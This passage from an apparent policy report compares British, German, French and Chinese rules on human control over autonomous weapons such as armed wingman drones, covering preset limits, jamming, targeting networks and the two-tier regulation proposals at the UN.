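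The word "involvement" is also weaker than "control". A planner who loads a map into a drone is involved in its mission, but may have no say over what it attacks. The ministry partly addressed this weakness in its annex by opposing systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate" involvement throughout their life cycle, but it did not explain what would make involvement meaningful. Elsewhere in the policy, it used the phrase "human control" freely.

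### Who decides what is appropriate

Several officials have to apply the rule before a weapon reaches the armed forces. As in Australia, lawyers review each new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The ministry promised to decide on human involvement just as systematically. It also adopted five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.

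The responsibility principle contains the most demanding requirement for a wingman. The official who formally accepts a system, whom the ministry calls the duty holder, should refuse it unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. The ministry also wanted a clear account of how people exercise control and its limits. For a drone, this should cover what happens when the link fails, although the ministry did not specifically ask for that.

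The ministry also noted that software can complicate human responsibility by sorting and filtering the information a decision-maker receives. Under the 2022 principles, the design team would have to account for this even if the pilot approved every shot.

In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into internal rules on dependable AI, JSP 936. These cover an AI system's whole life and require the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The research laboratory Dstl's work on human involvement also covers every stage of a system's life, not just the moment of attack. This is close to Australia's layered approach. The main difference is that Britain's policy sets a minimum, some appropriate kind of human involvement, but gives less detail on which limits must carry over from one stage to the next.

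The ministry had outside advice on AI ethics when it wrote the 2022 policy. Its advisory panel, which helped to write the general principles, included Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, the campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". However, the ministry acknowledged that the panel had played no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which contains the rule that matters most for armed drones.

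### Which wingmen the rule would permit

Britain has no armed wingman yet, so ministers can still build the rule into the design. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) provides £300 million over four years to start a British programme, about one-eighteenth of what it provides for the Typhoon. The plan calls for a demonstrator to fly "by at least 2030". The ministry says its figures are indicative and are not binding commitments.

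Ministers later hoped to have StormFighter in operation by the end of the decade, which leaves testers and lawyers very little time. They would have to do most of their work between a demonstrator's first flight and operational service, and if the demonstrator flew only in 2030, that period would be almost zero. An earlier flight by BAE's Brontanax would help, though a demonstrator with unfinished mission software might reveal little about how the final aircraft would choose targets.

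The Ministry of Defence wants the drones to fly far ahead of the pilots and expects them to help defend against aircraft and missiles in the 2030s. A drone far ahead of its controller is likely to face more jamming, and its designers will be tempted to rely on limits set in advance. The Royal Air Force's 2024 strategy calls for drones that can work without continuous human control. This is compatible with the 2022 rule, which does not require human involvement to be continuous.

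The table applies the rule to six imaginary designs. The judgements are inferences from the policy's wording, because the ministry has not published its own list.

| Design | Does the rule permit it? |
|---|---|
| The drone fires only after a pilot approves a particular target | Yes |
| It fires unless a pilot objects within ten seconds | Probably, as live supervision, if the pilot has a real chance to object |
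| It attacks hostile aircraft in a closed zone over the sea for 20 minutes, with or without a link | Probably, through limits set in advance |
| It attacks anything it recognises as a missile launcher, anywhere in a populated province, for a day | Doubtful, and it may also be unlawful |
| It can enlarge its own zone or add new types of target | No, unless people have limited those changes too |
| It selects and attacks targets with no limits from people and no supervision | No |

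The rule therefore doesn't require a person to approve each target. It clearly forbids only the last design, and the fifth when the software can exceed the limits people have set. Most serious proposals for armed wingmen fall somewhere between the second and fourth designs, where whether the rule allows them depends on what counts as "appropriate" human involvement.

The size of the limits matters as much as their existence. Suppose a square of countryside 10 kilometres across contains 100 harmless vehicles, and a drone's software mistakes 1% of them for missile launchers:

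100 × 0.01 = 1 false target

A square 50 kilometres across has 25 times the area. With the same density of traffic, it contains 2,500 harmless vehicles:

2,500 × 0.01 = 25 false targets

If the drone carried four bombs, it could drop all of them on the wrong vehicles in the larger square. In both cases, a commander has set the parameters and the software is the same. A useful version of the British rule would therefore limit the expected number of mistakes, or at least require commanders to estimate that number before they choose an area. It would also limit the number of attacks and set an end to the permission.

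Humanitarian law probably already bars commanders who know these figures from sending the drone into the larger square, because they must take precautions and must not cause excessive civilian harm. A defender of the existing wording could point this out, but the prohibition would then depend on humanitarian law and the quality of the test data, and the requirement for human involvement would add little.

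The effect of a stricter rule would depend on the mission. If a person had to approve each strike on a lorry in real time, the delay would matter little, because lorries move slowly and the drone can wait. The same requirement for every shot at a salvo of cruise missiles might let some of them through. The ministry could set separate rules for the two missions and publish them in general terms without revealing much to an enemy. A drone that flew both missions would then need two sets of permissions, and its software would have to keep them apart.

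Buying a foreign drone would make some of this harder, because the Royal Air Force might depend on another country's engineers to explain how the software set and enforced limits. Before the investment plan, Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, asked whether Britain would build its own large wingman or buy Australia's Ghost Bat or an American design. The plan's commitment to a British programme reduces this problem, though British companies may also be reluctant to reveal their code.

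StormShroud is a weak test of the rule because it carries jammers and no weapons. Humanitarian law defines an "attack" as an act of violence, and jamming a radar is not normally one. Deciding when the drone may jam is closer to authorising a radio transmission than to authorising lethal force.

Britain may have to choose between live supervision and preset limits for drones that fly with army helicopters before it does for those that fly with fast jets. Under Project NYX, the Ministry of Defence plans to spend £220 million on armed autonomous drones to work alongside Apache helicopters, with up to 24 by 2030. By then the air force might have only a demonstrator. Apaches attack vehicles and troops on the ground, where civilians are more likely to be nearby than in air combat, so the choice would matter more.

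### The Digital Targeting Web

The controller of a British wingman may receive targets that another person or other software has already chosen. The Digital Targeting Web is a plan to link sensors such as satellites and drones to weapons across the armed forces. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes it as a series of connected systems, with the first elements due in 2026. The Ministry of Defence has allotted it £1.8 billion over four years and wants to integrate autonomous systems with it in the 2030s.

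In such a network, a satellite might detect a missile launcher, software might match it with the nearest armed drone, and a commander hundreds of miles away might approve the attack. The pilot closest to the drone might have no part in the decision. Officials say that the web connects "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", which carry out the attack. Drone Wars UK interprets "deciders" as commanders with AI support. The word could equally cover software, and the rule of context-appropriate involvement should settle which meaning applies.

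ASGARD, the army's part of the web, is further along. The Ministry of Defence says British troops in Estonia already use it to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*, companies are developing software for the "decide" part of that process. The group calls the British rule on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and says nobody can know how it will work in practice.

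That criticism goes a little too far, because the rule does exclude a weapon with neither limits nor supervision. It is much stronger for systems like ASGARD. If software recommends a target and a person approves it, the weapon may not count as one that selects its own targets. The rule may then not apply, even though the software could have made most of the decision.

The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) gives companies developing the web the criterion "Assume automation; prove trust". It asks for processes that can run at machine speed, with explanations, records that nobody can alter and "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into the software so that it enforces them. One such rule might stop a drone from dropping a bomb within 500 metres of a hospital. These safeguards would make preset limits more reliable, but the criterion makes automation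 the starting point, and developers then have to show that it deserves trust.

On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on targeting slides that included the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". In automation, "by exception" usually means that the system runs by itself and a person steps in only when something unusual happens. For any function that includes firing, that would be level 6 at best on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

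The slogan's meaning depends on the task. If software sorts satellite pictures by default and an analyst looks at the odd ones, few people would object. If software attacks by default, a person would examine only the cases that the software found doubtful. Suppose it handles 1,000 decisions in an hour and flags 20 for a person. If it is wrong in 1% of the rest, the number of mistakes nobody examines is:

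980 × 0.01 = 9.8

A human who is involved only by exception can help only when the software flags a case as uncertain. A network that labelled an airliner as a bomber with high confidence would raise no exception.

Even on the more alarming reading, the slogan might comply with the wording of the 2022 rule, since the ministry accepts limits set in advance. But it would contradict the ministry's statement that human-machine teaming is its default. Officers put many phrases on slides that never become policy. Still, if the default has changed, the ministry should say so in a policy document.

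The Defence Investment Plan is a spending document, and none of its chapters, including those on weapons, land forces and the targeting web, permits or forbids strikes without human approval of each target. Some reports have claimed that the plan allows such strikes. They may have confused a change of policy with a possibility that has existed since 2022, when the ministry accepted preset parameters as a form of human involvement.

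### Speed and the person who approves

Critics of the web worry as much about hurried approval as about its absence. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American think tank's estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If ten people shared that work equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision:

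(10 × 3,600) / 1,000 = 36

That may be plenty for choosing a supply route but far too little for deciding whether people near a building are soldiers. The article, by a scholar of military ethics, also argues that AI changes how people think about targets, because those people become part of a joint system with the software. If so, adding a person at the end doesn't restore the judgement that person would have used alone.

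Some recent evidence supports this concern. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* relays Bloomberg's reporting on the American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at the US command responsible had relied too much on the AI in Maven, an American targeting system. Its maker, Palantir, later added functions that recheck the intelligence and look for reasons to reject a target. The evidence comes from unnamed officials and concerns another country's software, but it fits the earlier research on automation bias.

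There is also a serious argument for faster targeting. An enemy launcher may drive away within minutes, and the troops it fires at can die if approval is slow. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends delegating authority so that forces can act quickly while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. Speed and safeguards are compatible up to a point, since a lower-ranking officer who knows the area may decide faster than a distant general, and just as well. Beyond that point, going faster means that people examine each target less.

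It would help to measure where that point lies. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* criticises the programme for a "dearth of outcome metrics". The ministry could record how often a person rejects a recommended target, how long each decision takes and how many rejections later prove correct. If operators approved 999 of 1,000 recommendations, the software might be excellent or the operators might have stopped checking. Testers could tell which by inserting false targets.

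### Frameworks still to come

The Ministry of Defence promised in the investment plan policy frameworks for dependable AI and for the responsible use of AI. The first may be a revision of JSP 936, which already covers dependable AI. The second could explain what counts as appropriate human involvement in a wingman or a targeting network. The plan gives no publication date for either, and it is unclear whether the responsible-use framework has appeared. The ministry's first annual report on the plan's progress is due by July 2027.

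Political turnover has not helped. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that, over one summer, John Healey resigned as defence secretary, Dan Jarvis replaced him and Wes Streeting then replaced Jarvis, while Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister. The new government remained enthusiastic about military AI. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argued in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government's ambitions needed firmer limits.

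The government's approach to international regulation is similar to its approach at home. Also in October, the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran, replying for the Foreign Office, mentioned a UN resolution that Britain had co-sponsored, an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO (Anderson and Kumaran (2026), in *Armed Conflict*). She spoke of building understanding and practical ways to reduce risk, but did not propose a treaty or a minimum standard of human control. This is consistent with the 2022 policy of favouring norms and good practice over new legal definitions.

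Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence is giving some developers more freedom. In June 2026 it announced Taskforce RAID to speed up military AI. The taskforce has £100 million over four years and reports directly to the chief of the defence staff, and one of its four priorities is swarms of uncrewed systems. The ministry says that the taskforce has "permissions and operating freedoms" to match the speed of development, which Drone Wars UK says include exemptions from normal controls. If these exemptions extend beyond purchasing rules to JSP 936, they would remove some of the checks that make preset limits acceptable.

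The ministry's ethics advisory panel had earlier asked it to explain more clearly the human's role as a legal and moral part of the system, drawing on recent research into human control, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). The panel also thought the ministry could be more ambitious in shaping the law and norms for AI. Six months later, the investment plan announced a new AI Expert Advisory Group, which has replaced the ethics panel, according to Drone Wars UK.

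## German and French limits on autonomous weapons

Like Britain, Germany rejects fully autonomous weapons, and its definition of them is almost as loose as Britain's. The current wording is in the Bundesregierung's (federal government's) *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, a reply that the defence ministry sent to parliament on 31 March 2026. The government distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants fully autonomous weapons banned internationally, and international rules for those with autonomous functions under human control.

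The German government says it rejects weapons that are removed from human *Verfügungsgewalt*, which roughly means the power to decide what happens to a thing. A commander who decides when a drone takes off, where it may fight and when it must return has much of that power, even if software picks the targets. The government's wording has barely changed in years. Völkerrechtsblog's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020) quotes an earlier coalition agreement that rejected autonomous weapons "beyond the control of humans", and adds that the apparent harmony among the parties was deceptive because core issues remained in dispute.

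### A drone with approved targets

Suppose a German commander can give a wingman one of these orders before take-off:

- Destroy the radar at these coordinates.
- Destroy the four aircraft in the formation we are tracking.
- Destroy any bomber of this type inside this zone for the next 20 minutes.

A person has chosen the targets in the radar and formation orders, but only a class of targets in the bomber order, where the software decides which aircraft belong to the class and which to attack. The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair's understanding was that a particular formation picked out by military personnel is different from a class of targets, and that a weapon that chooses within a class still counts as autonomous.

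The German wording doesn't make this distinction. All three orders could involve autonomous functions under human control, if limits set in advance count as control. SWP (2022), a Berlin think tank, interprets the position Germany shares with France this way, with partially autonomous weapons selecting and attacking targets within a framework people have defined. Germany does not treat its Taurus cruise missiles as fully autonomous weapons, even though nobody can recall them after launch. This weakens a stricter reading, in which the bomber order puts the drone beyond human control as soon as jamming cuts its link.

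The AfD members of parliament who had put the questions also asked whether weapons would become less effective in foreseeable situations where significant human control was no longer possible, such as large drone swarms. The government said it saw no such danger because the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement. It did not say whether people could control such a swarm. Asked who would be responsible if a software fault led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government said only that lawyers would have to assess each case.

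German law requires the Bundestag, the country's parliament, to approve each armed deployment and set the framework for it. Britain and Australia have no such legal requirement. The Bundestag could in principle forbid wingmen to attack certain classes of targets on a particular mission, though a mandate is poorly suited to settling how long a pilot's approval lasts.

Germany has kept the same formula as its weapons have changed. In February 2026 the Bundestag approved the purchase of drones with warheads, subject to conditions (*Kamikaze drones for the German Armed Forces*). A month later, the government told parliament that AI-supported weapons were necessary for Germany's defence. The defence ministry now has a chief AI officer and a 46-page policy concept on AI. In managing risk, the ministry has to weigh the dangers of not using AI as well as those of using it. This could favour giving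 a wingman more autonomy if the alternative is losing a crewed fighter.

### SALA and SALIA

France has defined its limits in more detail. In January 2020 the armed forces minister asked a standing ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, for advice on lethal autonomous weapons. In its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the committee thought the word "autonomous" misleading, because people write every program, including one that lets a machine depart from its rules. It therefore distinguished weapons by whether they can go beyond the framework their commanders have set.

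A *SALA*, or lethal autonomous weapon system, is programmed to change its own operating rules beyond that framework, particularly its rules for engaging targets. It can then calculate a decision to act even if no commander has assessed the situation. A *SALIA*, or lethal weapon system integrating autonomy, performs tasks that may include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. Commanders who have assessed the situation can assign it these tasks for a limited time, in a limited area and under certain conditions, and they remain responsible.

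Because the definition of a SALIA includes engagement, a SALIA may choose a target and fire at it without anyone approving the shot. A French wingman carrying out the bomber order would therefore probably be a SALIA. The committee quoted a much broader definition of a SALA that two French members of parliament, Gouttefarde and de Ganay, had proposed in 2020. They defined it as a weapon able to choose and engage a target alone, without human intervention, in a changing environment. By that definition, the same wingman would be a SALA.

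The committee rejected SALA because they would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its armed forces. It also thought they gave no assurance of complying with humanitarian law and violated military ethics. It wanted France to refuse to make, export or use them, but would still let French researchers study how to defend against them.

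It accepted SALIA if France could provide five guarantees, known as the "5C" from their French initials.

| Guarantee | What the committee wanted | What it could mean for a wingman |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A clear chain of responsibility, and commanders who set the goal, area, time, constraints and rules of engagement for every mission | The drone cannot chase a bomber out of its zone |
| Risk control | Technical and operational validation before service and throughout the weapon's life, with lessons from operations | Testers repeat their work after a change to target recognition |
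| Compliance | Legal checks at the right points in the weapon's life | Lawyers examine the design before it is too late to change it |
| Knowledge | Training for commanders and operators, and informed political leaders | A pilot knows which aircraft the software tends to confuse |
| Trust | Qualification of the automated critical functions, and national mastery of the hardware and software | French engineers can inspect the code that selects targets |

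The committee recommended making these guarantees stricter. Only the chain of command may change a mission's objectives or cancel it, and it must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. One SALIA may not give another a mission that exceeds the original framework without the same approval. The committee also wanted rules for machine learning during a mission and, where appropriate, a way to switch the weapon off in an emergency.

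The rule on new frameworks has a real cost. If an enemy bomber 10 kilometres from the edge of the zone flies towards it at 250 metres per second, it escapes in:

10,000 / 250 = 40 seconds

A commander with a working link could extend the zone in that time. A jammed drone would have to let the bomber go, even if the bomber was about to attack a French ship. But the commander could avoid this by drawing a larger zone before take-off, and the committee set no maximum size.

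The committee also admitted that its boundary could be breached, because commanders might accept a weapon exceeding its specification if this occasionally brought a military advantage. It therefore didn't want to rely only on people using a SALIA properly, and wanted technical or organisational safeguards as well, such as certification or design features that prevent misuse. A hard limit in the flight software would be one example.

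The committee's conditions do not cover software that helps a person decide, such as a program that identifies a target before a human orders the attack. A wingman whose pilot approves each target the software suggests might therefore not have to meet the conditions that apply to a drone firing by itself. Such software could still weaken human judgement, and the committee knew about automation bias and warned of blind trust in the machine. A later opinion from the Comité d'éthique de la défense covers the armed forces' use of AI more generally, with nine principles and twelve recommendations.

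The ministry adopted a similar distinction. It condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons that could change their own rules for lethal force beyond the original framework when the first opinion appeared (ActuIA's *Intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*). France (2021) then based its UN proposals on the committee's recommendations.

### Two tiers at the UN

A two-tier approach to regulation prohibits some autonomous weapons and limits the rest (SIPRI's *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), the prohibited tier contained weapons operating "completely outside" a human chain of command and control. A joint working paper of August 2022, which Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden also signed, kept the word "completely".

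Minor (2023), in *Laws for LAWS*, describes a stricter version that prohibits autonomous weapons that do not allow for *sufficient* human control. In the bomber order, the commander set a zone, a time and a type of target, so the drone isn't completely outside human control. Someone could still argue that control is insufficient if nobody can check whether the aircraft the drone has found is a bomber or an airliner.

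The most detailed European proposal is in the annex to France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), which Germany, Italy and four other states co-sponsored. It defines weapons completely outside human control as those that can set their own objectives, or change their initial programme or mission framework, without human validation. It would also prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control as the law requires. A drone that hunts missile launchers across a populated province for a day might fail that last test even if a commander had set the boundary of its search area.

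States would have to regulate the remaining weapons by:

- assessing whether people can use them lawfully
- testing their reliability and training their operators
- controlling the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of their operation
- keeping human control throughout the weapon's life, including human approval of any substantial change to the mission.

Sweden signed the 2022 paper and Italy the 2024 proposal, so neither appears to differ from France and Germany on the basic division.

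The 2021 and 2022 papers state that operators should be able to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". This exception could matter a great deal in air combat, because jamming can make deactivation infeasible. If jamming is enough to satisfy the exception, the requirement no longer applies when the drone is hardest to supervise. A narrower exception, for a missile in the last seconds of its flight, would be easier to defend.

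In May 2026, as the German and French air forces considered new drones, the Bundesregierung (2026) reported that it was still pursuing this approach with France and a group of eleven states. France, Germany and Italy also supported the joint statement of September 2025 that Australia did not join (Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase close to Britain's. But in November 2026 the treaty's member states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). For now, each government decides how to apply the second tier.

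### Putting the rules into a combat aircraft

German engineers and officials tried to work out what such rules would mean for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish project for a new fighter, accompanying drones and the network connecting them. In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, set up an expert forum to propose ethical and legal "guard rails". Its members included the German defence and foreign ministries, universities, foundations and think tanks. The founders called the forum independent, though Airbus was also a main contractor for FCAS.

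The forum's stated aim was for a responsible person to have full control of the system at every moment, "whatever the circumstances" (DefenseMirror's *Franco German FCAS Sets Up Expert Commission For Responsible Use of Technologies*). Taken literally, this is stricter than either government's policy. It would rule out a jammed drone carrying out the bomber order, because no operator could stop the attack. The order would be compatible with the aim only if "full control" included limits set before take-off, which would be a very loose reading of the phrase.

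*The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (FCAS Forum, 2021) describes how Airbus engineers listed jobs that AI might do, chose eight, and checked them against an EU assessment list for trustworthy AI. Starting with specific jobs is sensible because the answer to a question such as "can the operator understand the result?" differs between route planning and target recognition.

Airbus then hired Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator using explainable AI, meaning software that gives reasons for its results in a form people can examine. Former fighter pilots, Airbus engineers and members of the forum took part. The work was meant to prepare for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS (Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*).

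The developers chose target detection, recognition and identification as their test case. *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS* (Grohs and Koch, 2023) presents a scenario in which the mission is to destroy an enemy power relay station near Affoltern, Switzerland. The enemy has gathered SA-22 air defence vehicles around the town. High-flying drones watch the area, which also contains many similar-looking civilian and friendly military trucks. A truck's shape is a poor clue to whether it carries an SA-22, because some countries mount the system on German-made trucks.

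Detection means noticing that something is there, recognition means working out what kind of thing it is, for example a truck with a missile launcher, and identification means establishing that it is an SA-22. Before anyone decides whether to attack, a person using this software needs to confirm that the marked vehicle is an SA-22 and that it belongs to the enemy. Explainable AI could help by highlighting the part of the image on which the software based its label. If it highlighted the wheels and cab instead of the launcher, the operator would have good reason to reject the result.

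Explanations take time to read, though. An operator who spent 15 seconds on each of 40 marked trucks would need ten minutes, and the trucks could have moved by then. Explanations can also mislead. The French ethics committee had warned that an intelligible explanation of a result may be hard to construct, because machine learning finds correlations that have no meaning for a human.

Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, argues that democracies must be able to defend themselves "at machine speed" if necessary. Acting at that speed is hard to reconcile with looking carefully at every truck. Separate settings for incoming missiles and ground vehicles, like the separate rules Britain could adopt, would ease this tension. But adopting them would be a military policy decision, which engineers shouldn't have to make alone.

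The forum's most useful conclusion was arguably its method of starting with a particular task and testing what the operator can understand. Its role was to advise and encourage public discussion, and it did not produce a binding standard. The FCAS Forum minutes record that the partner countries would need to compromise where their positions differed. Spain was interested in the ethics of target recognition but had not yet formalised its discussions. Germany's two nearer-term candidates, the Valkyrie and the CA-1 Europa, are separate from FCAS, so the forum's guard rails don't automatically apply to them.

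### A commander somewhere above the weapon

Critics can object that these formulas permit almost any weapon with a commander somewhere above it. Someone buys and launches every military drone and gives it a mission. If that person's limits count as human control, software can make every other decision. The armed forces may also lose very little by giving up the weapons in the prohibited tier. A French parliamentary report of 2020 has a heading stating that a fully autonomous lethal weapon is of no operational interest to the forces (Assemblée nationale).

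The phrase "critical decisions" leaves open whether a human must approve each target. In the 2022 paper, humans take critical decisions over the use of force. The measures listed there include communication links, the ability to deactivate the weapon and human approval of substantial changes to the mission, but not approval of each target. France's 2024 submission requires the chain of command to "retain the ability" to take such decisions, which a commander might do for 20 minutes without looking at any targets.

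France replies that the second tier imposes serious duties. People must make informed decisions about using the weapon and know enough about the potential target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that any attack is lawful. They must also define a precise mission limited in time, space and objectives. France argues that autonomy used in this way can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, and that regulators should not unduly restrict it.

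This reply successfully answers the broadest version of the objection. A commander who sent a drone to attack "enemy vehicles" without limits, or without knowing how often its software made mistakes, would break the rules France proposes. The reply is much weaker for the bomber order, where the commander has set sensible limits but the software still chooses whom to kill. France would probably defend that as acceptable human control over a closed zone at sea, while its critics would say the machine made the decision. Better testing would not resolve that disagreement.

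Germany has said less to defend its policy. It told the UN in 2025 that an effective framework of human control was a necessary condition for AI-based weapons (Germany), and it told its parliament that close cooperation between the foreign and defence ministries kept its policy coherent. In an SWP paper, Dahlmann and Dickow had urged the government to define "human control" first, perhaps in a strategic document from the defence ministry. The ministry now has a 46-page AI concept. In describing it to parliament, the government promised lawful, responsible, safe and reliable use but did not define human control.

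## China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons

Like France and Germany, China wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its prohibited category is much smaller, because a weapon must have five features at once to belong to it. China listed them in April 2018 in a paper for the UN expert group, from which *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
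- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **No termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

### Five conditions joined by "and"

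China repeated the list in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) and suggested that states work towards a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". A designer could therefore keep a weapon outside the proposed ban by removing any one characteristic.

The table applies the list to a wingman that waits for a pilot's approval and to one following the earlier order to destroy any bomber of one type inside a zone during a 20-minute period.

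| Feature | Waits for approval | Bomber order, link working | Bomber order, link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention in the whole task | No | Only if nobody steps in | Yes, unless the original order counts |
| No means of termination | No | No, the pilot can recall it | No, the order expires after 20 minutes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | No | No |
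| Evolution | No | No | No |
| Within China's ban? | No | No | No |

China's definition covers only weapons that meet all five of its conditions, so it excludes a wingman that its controller can recall, even if the wingman's software selects and attacks every target. Under France's 2024 proposal, meeting any one condition is enough, so an inherently indiscriminate weapon would be prohibited even if someone could switch it off.

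Some of the features also describe weapons that are already unlawful or that no air force would want. Additional Protocol I, which China has joined, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A drone that attacked regardless of the target would also endanger Chinese aircraft, and its own side could not stop it.

Evolution is the hardest feature to check. Developers can freeze a neural network's weights before a flight so that the drone does not learn in the air. But software with frozen weights can still store what it encounters and change its behavior in response, and it is unclear whether China would count that as evolution. It is also unclear whose expectations matter. An engineer may expect a combat agent to find new tactics without expecting any particular one. China acknowledged part of this problem in 2022, when it asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

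The 2022 paper is also ambiguous because it introduces the five as characteristics that unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to". This could mean that the list is only illustrative, which would widen the category, or that such weapons must have other features as well, which would narrow it further. The later sentence about all five characteristics fits the narrower interpretation better.

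The list is defensible because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, and states may find it easier to agree on a ban that covers only the worst imaginable weapons. They could then regulate the rest. But the rules for those other weapons would matter far more, because they would probably have to cover every loyal wingman now in development.

### A ban on use only

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modelled on the one that bans blinding lasers, according to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, but its April 2018 paper didn't repeat this support. A few days after releasing that paper, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) records that the proposal did not cover developing or producing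 them.

*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), by the American defence think tank CNAS, points out that on the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, because a state can build a weapon and promise not to use it, and a swarm need not carry weapons. But if the weapon already existed, other states would have little reason to rely on such a promise in a war. China could also deny that the promise covered a swarm its operators could recall, since that swarm would not have all five features.

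### Stopping a weapon "at any time"

China's rules for the weapons it would allow are stricter than its narrow ban suggests. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that weapons using AI must be under human control and that states must try to ensure "human suspension at any time". It also calls for people to bear final responsibility, and for training, accountability and restraint in research.

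The headline of The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) is correct, because the ministry addressed its demands to all countries and did not say which weapons China itself would refrain from building. The article also dismissed the position paper as "gibberish", which is too harsh, since requiring that people be able to suspend a weapon would be a real limit on its design.

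In 2022 China used these ideas to define acceptable autonomous weapons. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with humanitarian law. China would regulate them in tiers, and each state would choose its own measures.

A jammed wingman is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. If jamming cuts its link for 3 minutes of a 60-minute flight, its controller can't suspend it during those minutes. It therefore fails the test for an acceptable weapon, which humans must be able to suspend "at any time". But it isn't unacceptable either, because it can tell targets apart and does not evolve. China has no stated rule for this case. Designers could satisfy the test for an acceptable weapon by making the drone hold fire whenever it lost contact, and a strict reading would require them to.

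The words "at any time" also can't apply literally after a missile is launched, since many ordinary missiles can't be stopped in flight and would then fail the test too. China presumably means that people must be able to stop the aircraft until it fires.

China's other argument for regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them is that autonomy may affect only part of an attack. China divided the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argued that autonomy in some of these steps need not lead to indiscriminate attacks. It added that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy is not used in the chain. This is persuasive for a drone that only maps terrain, but much less so for a wingman that scouts for a fighter, because China includes observation in the chain.

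*CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a record of the 2022 talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, notes that China and the European states both proposed two categories of autonomous weapons but disagreed about what belonged in each. The European states also set a high threshold, weapons completely outside human control, but it resembles only one of China's five conditions.

### The statements of 2025 and 2026

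China's recent papers often mention human control but rarely mention the five features. In April 2025 the foreign ministry sent the UN a paper, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which called for a "people-centered approach" and for testing AI according to its level of risk. In a working paper submitted to the weapons convention in November 2025, China called the convention the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons. Neither paper includes the five features or the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. Both papers are quite general, so these omissions don't mean that China has abandoned either.

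The arms control white paper of the same month is more authoritative because it states the policy of the whole government. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office wrote that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war and bear ultimate responsibility. It called for all relevant weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

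European governments mostly justify human control by the need to obey humanitarian law and protect civilians. The Chinese government also requires compliance with the law, but the reason it gives here is a commander's concern that a weapon should not do anything nobody ordered. A drone that attacked a class of targets on a general's instructions would satisfy this concern, even if no person had looked at the individual targets.

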